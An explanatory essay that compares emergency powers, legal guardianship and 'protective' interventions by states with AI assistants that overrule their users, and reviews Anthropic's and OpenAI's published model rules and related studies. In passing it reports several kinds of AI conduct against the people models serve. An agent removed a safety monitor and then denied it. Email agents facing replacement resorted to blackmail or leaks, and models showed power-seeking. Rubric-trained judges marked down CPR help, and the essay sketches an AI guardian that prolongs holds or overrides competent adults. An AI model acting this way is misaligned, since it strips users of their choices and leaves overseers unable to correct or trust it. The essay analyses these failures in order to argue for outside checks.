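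Officials also find new uses for powers they already have. Presidents used the emergency Harry Truman declared in 1950 for the Korean War to get powers for the Vietnam War. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) describes a recent case, the emergency President Trump declared in January 2025 over insufficient energy production. Federal agencies have since relied on it to stop coal plants from closing and to shorten environmental reviews, while the same administration obstructed wind power, which would have added to the supply. Nearly 100 legal powers require only a declared emergency, so ending an emergency can mean losing tools that have little to do with the original crisis. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told Little that the Iran emergency continues for this reason, because the government still wants the sanctions.

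### The case for wide powers

The philosopher John Locke argued in 1689 that legislatures are too large and slow for a crisis, and that no law can foresee everything that might happen. He concluded that the executive must sometimes act without legal authority, or even against the law. Abraham Lincoln asked in 1861 whether the government should fall apart and all other laws go unexecuted to avoid breaking one. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule add, in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), that judges and legislators usually know less than the executive about a threat. They also doubt that emergency powers only ever grow.

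The American record gives them some support. More than 30 of the 91 emergencies have ended, although new declarations on much the same subject replaced several of them. The Hurricane Katrina emergency lasted less than two months, and Congress and the president ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023.

These are good arguments for letting someone act quickly and for not listing every permitted measure in advance, but much weaker ones for letting the same person decide when to stop. A legislature that is too slow for the first night can meet within a week and hear evidence by the sixth month. American courts do sometimes judge whether a ruler has used such power well, though Locke thought nobody on earth could. As Diamond explains, they are reluctant to rule on whether an emergency exists, but in February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that the president had imposed under emergency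 powers.

In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) accuses presidents of trying to make these powers unlimited. One bill would end every emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in 2024, but the full House never voted on it.

Ackerman's escalator is stricter, but eventually 21 members out of 100 could block measures that the other 79 thought vital, perhaps in the third year of a war, or demand favours for their votes. A government that expected to lose the next vote might also copy France and put the powers into ordinary law, which needs only a simple majority.

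### An AI system with nobody to ask

Suppose that, before the retired man's stroke, someone uses his password at three in the morning to order his assistant to send all $80,000 of his savings abroad. Nobody could reverse the transfer. The man is asleep, and neither he nor his daughter answers the phone. The assistant stops the payment.

This is close to the surgeon's case. The loss is serious and imminent, the man can't decide while he is asleep, the assistant has tried to reach someone who could, and he has never told it to let such payments through. The $60,000 loan to his friend is different because he is awake, understands the risk and has already answered. An assistant that called the loan an emergency could cite only the serious and imminent loss, which would itself be the assistant's own forecast.

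People outside the system could check some of the conditions better than others.

| Condition | What an outsider could check | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and imminent harm | The evidence the assistant had, and whether the man says in the morning that the order was false | If the assistant blocks an act permanently, nobody learns what it would have led to |
| No capacity | Whether the man was asleep or unconscious | If he was awake, a transcript may not show whether he understood |
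| No time to reach anyone | The phone company's record of calls | The assistant may have known about the danger hours earlier |
| No known refusal | Instructions that the man wrote and the bank keeps | The assistant may interpret them too narrowly |

The records should come from the bank or the phone company, since Shin found that models' own accounts of what they had done were unreliable. Capacity is the hardest condition to check when the person is awake and arguing. An exception that applied only when the system could not get an answer from anyone would avoid this problem, because the system would never have to judge whether an answer was competent. However, the system could not override a man who was awake but delirious, and would have to call a person to help him.

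The condition about time narrows a surgeon's power a great deal, but it might hardly narrow an AI system's power at all. There is time to ask if

time until the harm is irreversible > time to reach someone + time for them to decide

An assistant that can act in a millisecond is no more entitled to skip a ten-minute phone call than a slower one. But other machines can shorten the time available to ask before harm occurs. If a thief's software can empty an account in two seconds and its owner needs ten minutes to wake up and read a message, there is never time to ask. As more payments, trades and cyberattacks happen at machine speed, "no time to ask" will be true in almost every case.

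A large number of decisions can also leave nobody available to consent. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a bank's AI system flags 10,000 payments a night and the staff can review 500, leaving nobody available for the other 95%. The bank could increase that share by dismissing reviewers, so an outsider should also ask why nobody was available.

A system might also notice a danger but wait days to mention it, until a payment is about to go through, like the doctor who waits for the patient to lose consciousness. A reviewer could prevent this by counting the time from when the system first had the evidence. The rule on emergency research suggests starting even earlier, because it depends partly on whether anyone could have identified the patients beforehand. Although nobody can predict who will have a stroke next month, a bank already knows its customers and can ask them now how it should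 handle a strange payment at three in the morning.

Acting quickly can also allow an AI to intervene less. An assistant that holds the transfer until noon has nine hours to ask for consent, and the emergency exception no longer applies once there is time to ask. Some dangers don't allow a delay. A car that is about to hit a pedestrian has to brake, but braking takes seconds and gives the car no continuing power over anyone.

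The hold gives the assistant such a power, and if the assistant decides when to lift it, the hold can last for the same reasons as a state of emergency. A week without theft would look like proof that the hold was working, one more day would always seem safer, and the hold would also stop the loan to the friend. The bank could prevent this by releasing the money at noon unless the man, or someone he had named, asked it not to. If he were in hospital that day and nobody else answered, the thief would get the $80,000. A bank employee with authority to extend the hold for a day could prevent that loss, as long as the bank kept someone on duty to do it.

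## When states claim to protect other peoples

Governments mostly use emergency powers on people in their own territory, but they have also claimed authority over other peoples to protect them. Well into the twentieth century, they openly described those peoples as wards. In 2005, UN members agreed on a much narrower principle, the Responsibility to Protect, which covers mass killing and similar crimes. States have since misused that principle too, usually by deciding for themselves that others needed their protection.

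### Peoples as wards

Around 1830 the state of Georgia passed laws to abolish the Cherokee government and take its land, and the Cherokees asked the US Supreme Court to block the laws. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice John Marshall refused to hear the case because the Cherokees were not a foreign state. He called tribes like theirs "domestic dependent nations" and compared their relationship to the United States to "that of a ward to his guardian".

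Doctrine of Discovery's *The Marshall Trilogy* quotes a passage in which Marshall wrote that most of the judges accepted that the Cherokees were a state "capable of managing its own affairs and governing itself". He did not find them incompetent, yet they were wards of a country that claimed title to their land "independent of their will", as he put it. Under modern guardianship law, such an interest in the ward's property would count against a guardian.

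Marshall set no test by which the Cherokees could stop being wards. In 1832 the court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia ignored the ruling. Six years later American soldiers forced about 16,000 Cherokees from their homes, and perhaps 4,000 died in the camps or on the way west. In 1903 the court again cited the tribes' wardship when it let Congress override a treaty with the Kiowa and Comanche.

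After the First World War, the victors divided up Germany's colonies and much of the Ottoman Empire as "mandates" of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN. Article 22 of the League's Covenant, reproduced in the United Nations' *Question of Palestine*, describes the inhabitants as "not yet able to stand by themselves" in "the strenuous conditions of the modern world". It calls their well-being "a sacred trust of civilization" and gives their tutelage to "advanced nations". Those nations had done much to create the conditions that were used to justify their tutelage of others.

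The governments in charge had to send the League a report every year, much as a guardian reports to a court. But the League's Mandates Commission could not inspect the territories, and the inhabitants had to send their complaints through the government they were complaining about.

Article 22 set no deadlines, and the wait for independence varied widely. Iraq waited 12 years. Britain, which held the mandate, told the League in 1932 that Iraq was ready, after signing a treaty that let Britain keep its air bases there. South West Africa, now Namibia, waited 70 years. The UN General Assembly ended South Africa's mandate in 1966, and in 1971 the UN's International Court of Justice told South Africa to leave, but it stayed until 1990. The League had dissolved long before then. In its *Resolution on Mandates* (1946), the League's assembly had expressed "satisfaction" with how the League's own organs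 had supervised the system.

### The Responsibility to Protect

In 1994 the UN failed to stop a genocide in Rwanda, and in 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia without UN approval over its treatment of Kosovo. Canada then set up the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty to work out when outsiders should use force to protect people from their own government, or from its collapse. The commission's report, *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), argued that sovereignty carries a duty to protect the population, and that if a state is unwilling or unable to do so, the duty passes to other states.

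World leaders adopted a shorter version in paragraphs 138 and 139 of the UN General Assembly's *2005 World Summit Outcome A/60/L.1* (2005). It requires states to protect people from mass atrocities and allows others to act through the UN when a state fails to.

| Criterion for using force | Commission, 2001 | World Summit, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause | Large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, happening or feared | Genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing or crimes against humanity, when national authorities "manifestly fail" to protect people |
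| Right intention | The main purpose is to stop human suffering | Not included |
| Last resort | Good grounds for believing that lesser measures would not have worked | Peaceful means are "inadequate" |
| Proportional means | The smallest, shortest and least intense operation that would protect people | Not included |
| Reasonable prospects | A reasonable chance of success, and results unlikely to be worse than those of doing nothing | Not included |
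| Right authority | The Security Council first, with other routes if it fails to act | The Security Council, case by case |

The biggest change concerned who could authorise an intervention. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto a resolution. The commission wanted them to promise not to block an intervention that had majority support unless their own vital interests were at stake. If the Council still did nothing, the General Assembly could back the intervention by a two-thirds vote, or a regional organisation could act and seek the Council's approval afterwards. The commission also warned the Council that if it failed to act, concerned states "may not rule out other means".

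The summit left out these alternatives, so no state can appoint itself protector under the 2005 text. But any permanent member can block a rescue, and governments said only that they were "prepared" to act. They also left out the criteria of right intention, proportional means and reasonable prospects, which would have given them an agreed way to judge an operation once the Council had authorised it.

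### Libya in 2011

In February 2011 Libyans rose up against Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled for more than 40 years. By mid-March his army was closing in on the rebel city of Benghazi, and he had promised to show his opponents no mercy. On March 17 the Security Council passed Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. It authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians under threat of attack, but ruled out a foreign occupation force.

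Air strikes stopped the advance on Benghazi within days, but the bombing lasted seven months. In April the leaders of the United States, Britain and France wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. The rebels rejected an African Union ceasefire plan that Gaddafi had accepted. NATO kept bombing his forces while the rebels advanced. In October, rebels caught and killed him after an air strike on his convoy.

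The three leaders may have been right that civilians would never be safe under Gaddafi. But the same reasoning could justify removing any government that might attack its people again, and the Council had not authorised anyone to choose Libya's government. The commission had said that the aim of such operations should be "protection of a population, not defeat of a state".

The Council had also set no end date. Members who thought NATO had gone too far could stop it only by passing another resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. The veto can therefore make an intervention as hard to end as it was to start, much as the president's veto makes it hard for Congress to end a national emergency.

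After the war, militias kept their weapons, and a second civil war began in 2014. A parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that the British government had overestimated the threat to civilians and had let a limited intervention turn into regime change. Defenders of the intervention reply that Gaddafi's army might have massacred people in Benghazi, and that more people died in Syria, where no one intervened early to protect civilians. Nobody can know what would have happened in Benghazi without the air strikes.

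In November 2011 Brazil responded to what had gone wrong in Libya by proposing "responsibility while protecting". States that used force would have to keep to their mandate and do less harm than they prevented, and the Security Council would monitor how they interpreted its resolutions, much as a court reviews a guardian's conduct. Western governments were wary of restricting military operations, Brazil soon stopped promoting the idea, and the Council never adopted it. Russia had already cited Libya in October, when it and China vetoed a resolution on Syria, though Russia was also protecting an ally.

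### Russia's claims about Georgia and Ukraine

In August 2008 Georgian forces shelled the capital of South Ossetia, a breakaway region where Russia had peacekeepers. Russia invaded Georgia, and its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, invoked the responsibility to protect. Russian officials alleged genocide and said 2,000 civilians had died, although Russian investigators later counted 162. An EU inquiry concluded in 2009 that Georgia had started the war without legal justification. It also found that Russia had gone far beyond reasonable defence and that the genocide claim was unfounded.

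Russia also said it was protecting its own citizens. It had given passports to most South Ossetians in the years before the war, so it had created many of the citizens it claimed to protect. An AI guardian could similarly broaden its definition of a ward.

On February 24, 2022, President Vladimir Putin said the purpose of invading Ukraine was "to protect people who have been subjected to abuse and genocide", as the ICJ's *Allegations of Genocide* (2024) records. He was referring to people in the Donbas, the region of eastern Ukraine where Russian-backed forces had fought the government since 2014. UN monitors had recorded 25 civilian deaths from that conflict in 2021, and they have verified more than 15,000 civilian deaths in Ukraine since the invasion.

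Two days after Putin's speech, Ukraine asked the ICJ to rule that the accusation was false and that Russia had misused the Genocide Convention, the treaty that obliges states to prevent and punish genocide. In March 2022 the court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations while the case continued, but Russia did not. In February 2024 the judges decided, twelve to four, that they had no power to rule on the invasion in this case. They reasoned that even if Russia had accused Ukraine in bad faith as a pretext for war, it would have broken other rules of international law, not the convention. They added that a state's duty to prevent genocide does not permit it to break those other rules.

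This left Ukraine with only its claim that there is "no credible evidence" that it committed genocide in the Donbas. At that stage, Russia had argued that there was no dispute to decide, because it had never formally sought to hold Ukraine responsible under the convention. Russia then filed counter-claims accusing Ukraine of committing genocide, inciting it and failing to prevent it. On December 5, 2025, the court admitted eight of them by eleven votes to four.

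Donets, Bezhanishvili and colleagues (2026), in *ICJ’s Recent Order in Ukraine v Russia Genocide Case*, call the result a "glaring asymmetry" because Russia can now ask the court to hold Ukraine responsible for genocide, while Ukraine can ask only for a declaration that it is innocent. They work on legal cases about Russia's invasion and are hardly neutral, but several dissenting judges raised similar concerns. The Russian state news agency TASS presented the order as recognition that Moscow's arguments were valid, although the judges had only agreed to hear them.

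According to Ukrinform's *Genocide case*, Ukraine's next written arguments in the case are due on December 7, 2026, and Russia's a year later, so the court is unlikely to rule before 2028. In November 2026, Ukrinform reported, Ukraine's ambassador to the UN asked the General Assembly and the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, to respond to Russia's refusal to carry out the court's decisions.

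The Gambia used the same convention without sending soldiers. In 2019 it accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and in November 2026 the court agreed. Justice in Conflict's *What the ICJ’s ruling means for our understanding of genocide* (2026) notes that the court had never before found a state guilty of committing genocide. An impartial body can therefore test a claim that a people needs protection, but this ruling came seven years after the accusation and nine years after the Myanmar army's worst attacks, in 2017.

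### Protective claims in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 Israel bombed Syrian government forces and the defence ministry in Damascus, saying it was protecting the Druze, a religious minority, during deadly fighting in southern Syria. The danger to the Druze was real, but Israel also wanted to keep the Syrian army away from its border. The UN Security Council had not authorised the strikes.

President Trump said that American air strikes in Nigeria that December were aimed at Islamic State fighters who were killing Christians. Nigeria's government had agreed to the strikes, which makes this case very different from an invasion. But it rejected Trump's account of who needed protecting, because the militants killed Muslims too.

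In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to New York to face drug charges. Trump said the United States would run the country until there could be a proper transition. The arrangement he described was much like a mandate, since the intervening government would decide when the country was ready, although the operation was not mainly about protecting Venezuelans.

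### The price of not acting

In 1994, extremists in Rwanda killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, in about 100 days. According to ICISS, UN officials and some permanent members of the Security Council knew that people connected to the government were planning genocide. The UN already had troops in the country, and there were credible ways to prevent much of the killing. Two weeks after the killing began, the Council voted to cut the force from about 2,500 soldiers to 270.

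Some states that intervened without permission have ended atrocities. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and overthrew the Khmer Rouge, under whom well over a million people had died. Vietnam had its own reasons for going to war and kept its army there for ten years. Still, Cambodians would probably have been worse off if Vietnam had waited for the Security Council's approval.

Kosovo is the hardest case to classify. Yugoslav forces were killing and expelling ethnic Albanians, and Russia would have vetoed a resolution authorising force. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 and killed about 500 civilians. Yugoslav forces drove out most of the refugees after the bombing began, so NATO may have made the expulsions worse before it ended them. An independent commission chaired by the South African judge Richard Goldstone called the war "illegal but legitimate".

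The Independent International Commission on Kosovo called NATO's 1999 intervention "illegal but legitimate." That phrase keeps the rule against using force without UN authorization while excusing one breach of it, as a jury might excuse a driver who sped to reach a hospital. But unlike the jury, the ICJ never judged whether the breach was excusable. When Yugoslavia sued NATO members there, the court decided that it had no jurisdiction. Russia later cited Kosovo to defend its own interventions.

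After NATO's success in Kosovo, the interveners also had to work out how to leave. ICISS warned in 2001 that outside administrators who excluded local people could create "an unhealthy dependency" and delay the return to self-government. It said interveners should aim "to do themselves out of a job". The UN mission that began administering Kosovo in 1999 has handed most of its powers to local institutions but is still open.

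### What the abuses discredit

Russia's wars are weak evidence against the Responsibility to Protect, because the 2005 principle requires the Security Council's authorisation and Russia never had it. In 2022 Putin also claimed to be acting in self-defence, and few people would abolish the right of self-defence because he misused it. The intervention in Libya is better evidence because the Council authorised it. It suggests permission at the start is not enough without an end date or someone able to stop the operation.

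The case against letting states authorise themselves doesn't depend on bad faith. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20 states could intervene in a country, and that each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a massacre is about to happen there. If any of them may act alone, the chance that at least one does so by mistake is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Requiring many states to agree would make such mistakes rare, but giving individual states a veto allows any one of them to block a justified rescue. If each of the five permanent members has a 20% chance of doing so for its own reasons, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

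The commission's alternative, a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly, avoids both problems because no single state could start a war or prevent a rescue. Getting that many votes in time would be hard, and the Assembly can only recommend action. Even so, Rwanda seems a better argument for adding a second body that can endorse intervention than for letting each state decide alone.

### A guardian without rivals

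An AI system that claimed to be protecting a population would raise the same questions as a state making that claim. Someone would have to check that the danger was real, that the system did only what it had permission to do, and that it stopped once the danger had passed. The system might have one advantage over a state, in that it would not be seeking land or air bases. But this would not ensure that it kept to its mandate, since the leaders who bombed Libya could have been entirely sincere and still have exceeded theirs.

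Other states can challenge a false claim of protection without the claimant's permission. In March 2022, 141 countries voted to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and many sent Ukraine weapons. EU investigators could examine what happened in Georgia, and British MPs could question their own government's account of Libya. An AI system with overwhelming power might control the weapons, communications and records that its challengers would need. Its position would be closer to that of the United States in 1838, when the Cherokees had a favourable court ruling but no ally strong enough to enforce it.

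If several AI systems had similar power, they might contest one another's claims as states do, but that would help only if they could disagree. In the example of the 20 states, each made its mistakes independently. Twenty copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake, so their agreement would be little better evidence than the opinion of one copy. Systems from different developers might also share an interest in being guardians. The League's Mandates Commission drew most of its members from countries with colonies of their own, and none from the peoples under mandate.

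## Rules for AI systems and what guardianship law would add

The companies that build AI systems also write most of the rules about when those systems may overrule people, so they too largely supervise themselves. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI a Model Spec for its GPT models. Both companies tell their models to let people make their own decisions and to accept correction. Guardianship law covers what should happen when someone needs help with those decisions, and most of its safeguards have no working equivalent for AI systems yet.

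### Autonomy and oversight in the written rules

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells Claude to respect people's right to make choices about their own lives, including choices Claude would not make, and to care about their long-term well-being. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy.

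When Claude disagrees with an instruction, it may object, suggest something else or decline to take part. It must not deceive anyone, sabotage the work, or resist shutdown or retraining. Anthropic adds that even a refusal can be unsafe if Claude uses it as leverage to gain wider influence.

Anthropic's main reason for asking Claude not to act alone is that it wants people to be able to trust Claude on the evidence they have. Claude might be sure that acting alone would do good, and might be right, but people don't have Claude's evidence. In the off-switch game, a machine stops deferring once it is sure enough of itself, but Anthropic's reason would still apply to a machine that was sure and correct. Anthropic also tells Claude, for now, to more or less rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, because it doubts that Claude's judgement is good enough yet. That reason would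 weaken as Claude's judgement improved.

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

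OpenAI wants GPT to work out what people mean and not just follow their words, but a model that does this could infer wishes they don't have. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse". GPT may point out something the user has overlooked, such as the chance that they will regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. An assistant that followed this rule could tell the retired man that he might miss his $60,000, and would then send the money. The rule would also prohibit Goertzel's idea of predicting what a majority would say instead of asking them.

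KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the new Spec also has a section on human oversight, under which GPT should stay correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ more about what a model should care about. OpenAI explained in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. A commenter in the forum discussion *Claude’s new constitution* reports that some people consider this safer than Anthropic's approach, because a model with long-term goals can more easily conclude that it must subvert human control "for the greater good". Anthropic worries that a model trained only to conform would have no ethics to fall back on if it stopped conforming. Both dangers are real, and nobody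 seems to have tested which approach produces fewer self-appointed guardians.

### Self-harm, minors and danger to others

When a life is at risk, Claude should point the person to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if the business deploying it has told it not to. A user may ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, but Claude should agree only if it sees no signs of danger. OpenAI extended its self-harm guidance in October 2025 to cover delusions and mania, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025). OpenAI also told its models to support users' relationships with other people and discourage dependence on the assistant. In all these cases, the model may tell people things they don't want to hear, but they can ignore what it says.

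The rules for minors are more protective. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* sets out the company's promise to give teenagers stronger guardrails, safer alternatives and encouragement to seek help from people they trust. If a teenager is at imminent risk, the model should urge them to contact emergency services. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes an August 2026 update that clarified how models should relate to teenagers. Anthropic tells Claude to adjust its behaviour if there are signs that it is talking to a minor, but not to assume someone's age from weak evidence. Age has an advantage over competence as a standard because a cleverer model cannot raise the threshold. But a model that has to guess someone's age can mistake an adult for a child, so adults need a way to correct it.

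Both companies rely mainly on their models refusing requests that could endanger other people. Anthropic lists a few things that Claude must never do, whatever the argument, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. These limits restrict Claude's own actions, so it must not help with a biological attack but has no licence to do whatever would prevent one. A night watchman or an AI nanny would have to prevent attacks, which would require surveillance and force.

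OpenAI has asked slightly more of its models. An earlier version of its Model Spec told them to proactively try to prevent imminent real-world harm, without overstepping or prescribing a solution. But OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also told them not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality.

### How closely models follow the rules

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 2,360 questions, 20 for each rule that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google had published. In the main comparison, each company's model answered the questions about that company's rules and then judged whether its own answers complied. Anthropic's model judged 81.6% of its answers compliant, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%.

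The researchers chose many of the questions for their difficulty, so models probably do better in ordinary use. Google's score is based on rules Google researchers wrote in 2022 for an experimental chatbot. The models are also old, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since rewritten their rules.

Some apparent failures were good answers. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm called for disclaimers and generic advice. In one example, the judges marked down every model shown for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR could save the person's life. Ahmed and colleagues blame the rule's wording and judges that applied it too literally. If a company used such judges in training, models could learn to withhold help because of a rule meant to stop them from overstepping.

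More recent evidence is less systematic. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Anthropic also concedes, in the introduction to *Claude's Constitution*, that Claude may fall short of that document. None of this shows how often a model overrules a competent adult for their own good.

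### What training achieves

Companies cannot train a model on every decision it will face, so it matters whether good behaviour carries over to new situations. In "Teaching Claude Why" (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that it sometimes does. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

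Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, got a similar result with Qwen 3.6-27B, an openly available Chinese model. They gave it a set of rules adapted largely from Claude's constitution and had it write pairs of dilemmas that differed in one important fact, such as whether someone had authorised an action. They then trained it on its best answers. The training used only single replies, but the model also behaved better when it acted as an agent over many steps. In one test, an email agent learned that it was about to be replaced and could resort to blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die. The rate of such behaviour fell from 79.1% to 3.8%, and the rate on a separate test of power-seeking fell from 56.6% to 19.7%.

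Another version of the training rewarded the model only for following the general rules, as judged by the model itself. The model became slightly more willing to carry out harmful requests. Adding specific criteria for each dilemma fixed this, which suggests that a model can satisfy its own reading of a broad principle while behaving worse.

Training can also raise a test score without improving behaviour elsewhere, as the direct training in "Teaching Claude Why" did, and a company may not know in advance how widely an assistant will apply what it learns. An assistant could learn to respect the retired man's choice about the loan, pass every test involving money, and still try to overrule him when he refuses an operation.

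Matched pairs could also help here if a company trained its model on pairs of decisions that differ only in whether the person understands the risk, and if the pairs covered medical choices as well as loans.

### Translating the legal safeguards

A company's rules set out how a model should behave. Guardianship law would add a requirement that other people check whether the guardian is wrong, because even a sincere guardian may be.

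| Question | Safeguard for an AI guardian | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The person in advance, or a court, for listed powers only | Users grant access to accounts, within limits the developer sets |
| Who finds incapacity? | A judge, with evidence from an independent evaluator | Models look for signs of risk or youth themselves |
| Who speaks for the person? | A lawyer or adviser the system did not choose | Published rules, but no advocate |
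| Which interests disqualify it? | The developer's revenue and the system's own continuation | Instructions to disregard them |
| How far may it go? | The least restrictive step that works | Instructions to warn, ask or decline |
| Who reviews it? | An outside body that can see the records and overrule it | Company tests and some outside reviews |
| How does its power end? | On a fixed date, or when someone else withdraws its access | Users can withdraw access, and developers can retrain or retire models |

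Suppose the retired man's assistant notices that he has paid the same gas bill three times this month and has twice asked it to send money to his late brother. These are reasons to doubt his capacity, whereas the loan was only a choice the assistant disagreed with. The assistant should tell him what it has noticed and, if he agreed to this beforehand, tell his daughter, who could petition a court. The assistant should not also be the evaluator or the guardian, because it would be confirming its own suspicion.

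An outside finding matters more when a system has many users. In a made-up example, a bank's system watches ten million customers, 1% of whom can no longer manage large payments. It correctly flags 95% of those people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. That means it flags 95,000 people who need help and 495,000 who don't, so about five in six of the people it flags are competent. This might be acceptable if a flag leads only to a friendly phone call, but if a flag freezes the account, the system takes control from almost half a million people who can manage without help.

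A court could not hear 590,000 cases, but it wouldn't have to if the phone calls settled most of them. In the remaining cases, the man's lawyer should receive the bank's records as well as the assistant's account. Before losing control of his money, the man himself would need a page in large type that explains his own case in terms he can understand. Publishing an AI system's rules is useful but would not meet that need. Anthropic says it wrote the constitution mainly for Claude and favoured precision over accessibility. An article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* questions that choice of audience and asks for more transparency about it.

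### Conflicts of interest

If the bank earns 2% a year on deposits, the man's $60,000 loan would cost it $1,200 a year. If he pays a developer $20 a month for the assistant, the developer loses $240 a year when he learns to manage without it. The assistant may also have something like an interest of its own, because a finding that he had recovered would end its job. The email agents in Zhang and colleagues' tests often behaved badly when they were about to be replaced.

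Anthropic tells Claude to give the company's interests no special weight when informing or advising people, although Claude may consider how its own conduct could harm the company. OpenAI's 2025 Spec told models not to pursue OpenAI's revenue or their own preservation as ends in themselves. These are good instructions, but they rely on a system with a conflict of interest to ignore it. Guardianship law usually excludes a candidate who has such a conflict, however honest they seem. Under that rule, neither the assistant nor another model from the same developer could decide whether the man still needed it.

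The rules raise a similar problem because the companies can change them. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* proposes that Anthropic promise to consult Amanda Askell, who led the writing, and the latest Claude Opus about any change, and to say publicly if it overrules either of them. This is less demanding than the approval by three quarters of the states needed to amend the US Constitution. It would make changes more visible, but neither Askell nor Claude is independent of Anthropic. In 2025 OpenAI compared the views of members of the public with its Spec and found that they mostly agreed. It used one of its own models to interpret the Spec and acknowledged that this could bias the comparison.

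### From advice to override

The least restrictive alternative becomes a series of steps, each of which requires more authority:

1. The assistant gives the man its estimate and its reasons.
2. It asks him to confirm, or waits two days, if he chose that setting himself.
3. It holds a payment that may not be his until noon, and only a bank employee can extend the hold.
4. It declines to send the money and tells him immediately, so that he can go to the bank.
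5. A judge blocks one transaction.
6. A judge gives a person or system listed powers over the account until a fixed date.

The assistant can warn, wait, hold or decline without a court order. It cannot block his payments at the bank or take over the account on its own authority, however often he ignores its warnings. For the loan, it should do no more than give its estimate and wait out any delay he has requested, because he understands the risk and clearly gave the instruction himself.

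The companies' rules cover much of what an assistant may do on its own. Claude should tell users what it won't help with, even if it doesn't explain why, so that they can look elsewhere. Mowshowitz notes that GPT should not get around a prohibition by delegating, so an assistant that may not block a payment should not ask the bank's AI system to block it. Neither company has a procedure for a judge to authorise actions beyond those the rules allow, and courts would probably have to create one.

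### Review and removal

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports. An outside review resembles the work of a court visitor, who checks a guardian's account. But a risk report concerns the dangers of a company's models in general. METR did not investigate whether an assistant had wrongly blocked someone's payment, and it had no power to remove an assistant.

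Academics can also test models against a company's published rules, as Ahmed and colleagues did, but tests that use invented questions cannot show what an assistant did in a particular customer's account.

Auditors hired by a company to examine individual cases would be less independent than a judge, because the company pays them. The customer would still need a hearing before someone with the power to return control of the account.

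Ending a guardian's power requires someone else who can make its decisions ineffective. A court can do this to a human guardian by revoking the guardian's letters of office. An AI guardian could have a digital credential that expired after six months unless a court renewed it. A bank would check the credential before each payment and refuse to pay if the court had cancelled it. An updated model would need a new appointment, since it might judge things differently from the model the court approved.

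Credentials that expire are technically easy to implement because ordinary software already uses them, but they work only if the assistant does not also control the bank's system for checking them. Anthropic says in its constitution that it expects to give AI systems more independence as trust in them grows. It considers granting high-stakes power that nobody could take back a much larger step, and wants to avoid it for now.

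### What restraint costs

These limits will sometimes let preventable harm happen. The man might give a swindler $500 a month for two years. The six steps allow brief emergency holds, which would help with sudden thefts, but each of these payments would be too small to trigger one. If he had named nobody for the assistant to contact, it could only keep warning him, and he would lose $12,000.

Defenders of a stronger guardian are right that this is a loss. To compare it with the harm from wrongful interventions, a bank could run a trial with consenting customers, giving some only warnings and others warnings plus a call from a trained employee. It should measure money saved, mistaken interventions and customers' later skill. Without such evidence, the case for stopping at a phone call is that the bank can easily correct a mistaken call, whereas a mistaken takeover may leave the customer less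 able to recover their account.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems should help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. Someone who wants to save for old age may also want to spend the money tonight, and an assistant that always followed the latest wish would serve that person poorly. The paper acknowledges that a system meant to help people flourish could become paternalistic. It distinguishes "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to help them act on their own longer-term goals, from "technocratic imposition". It also calls for many centres of oversight, so that no single institution decides what a good life is.

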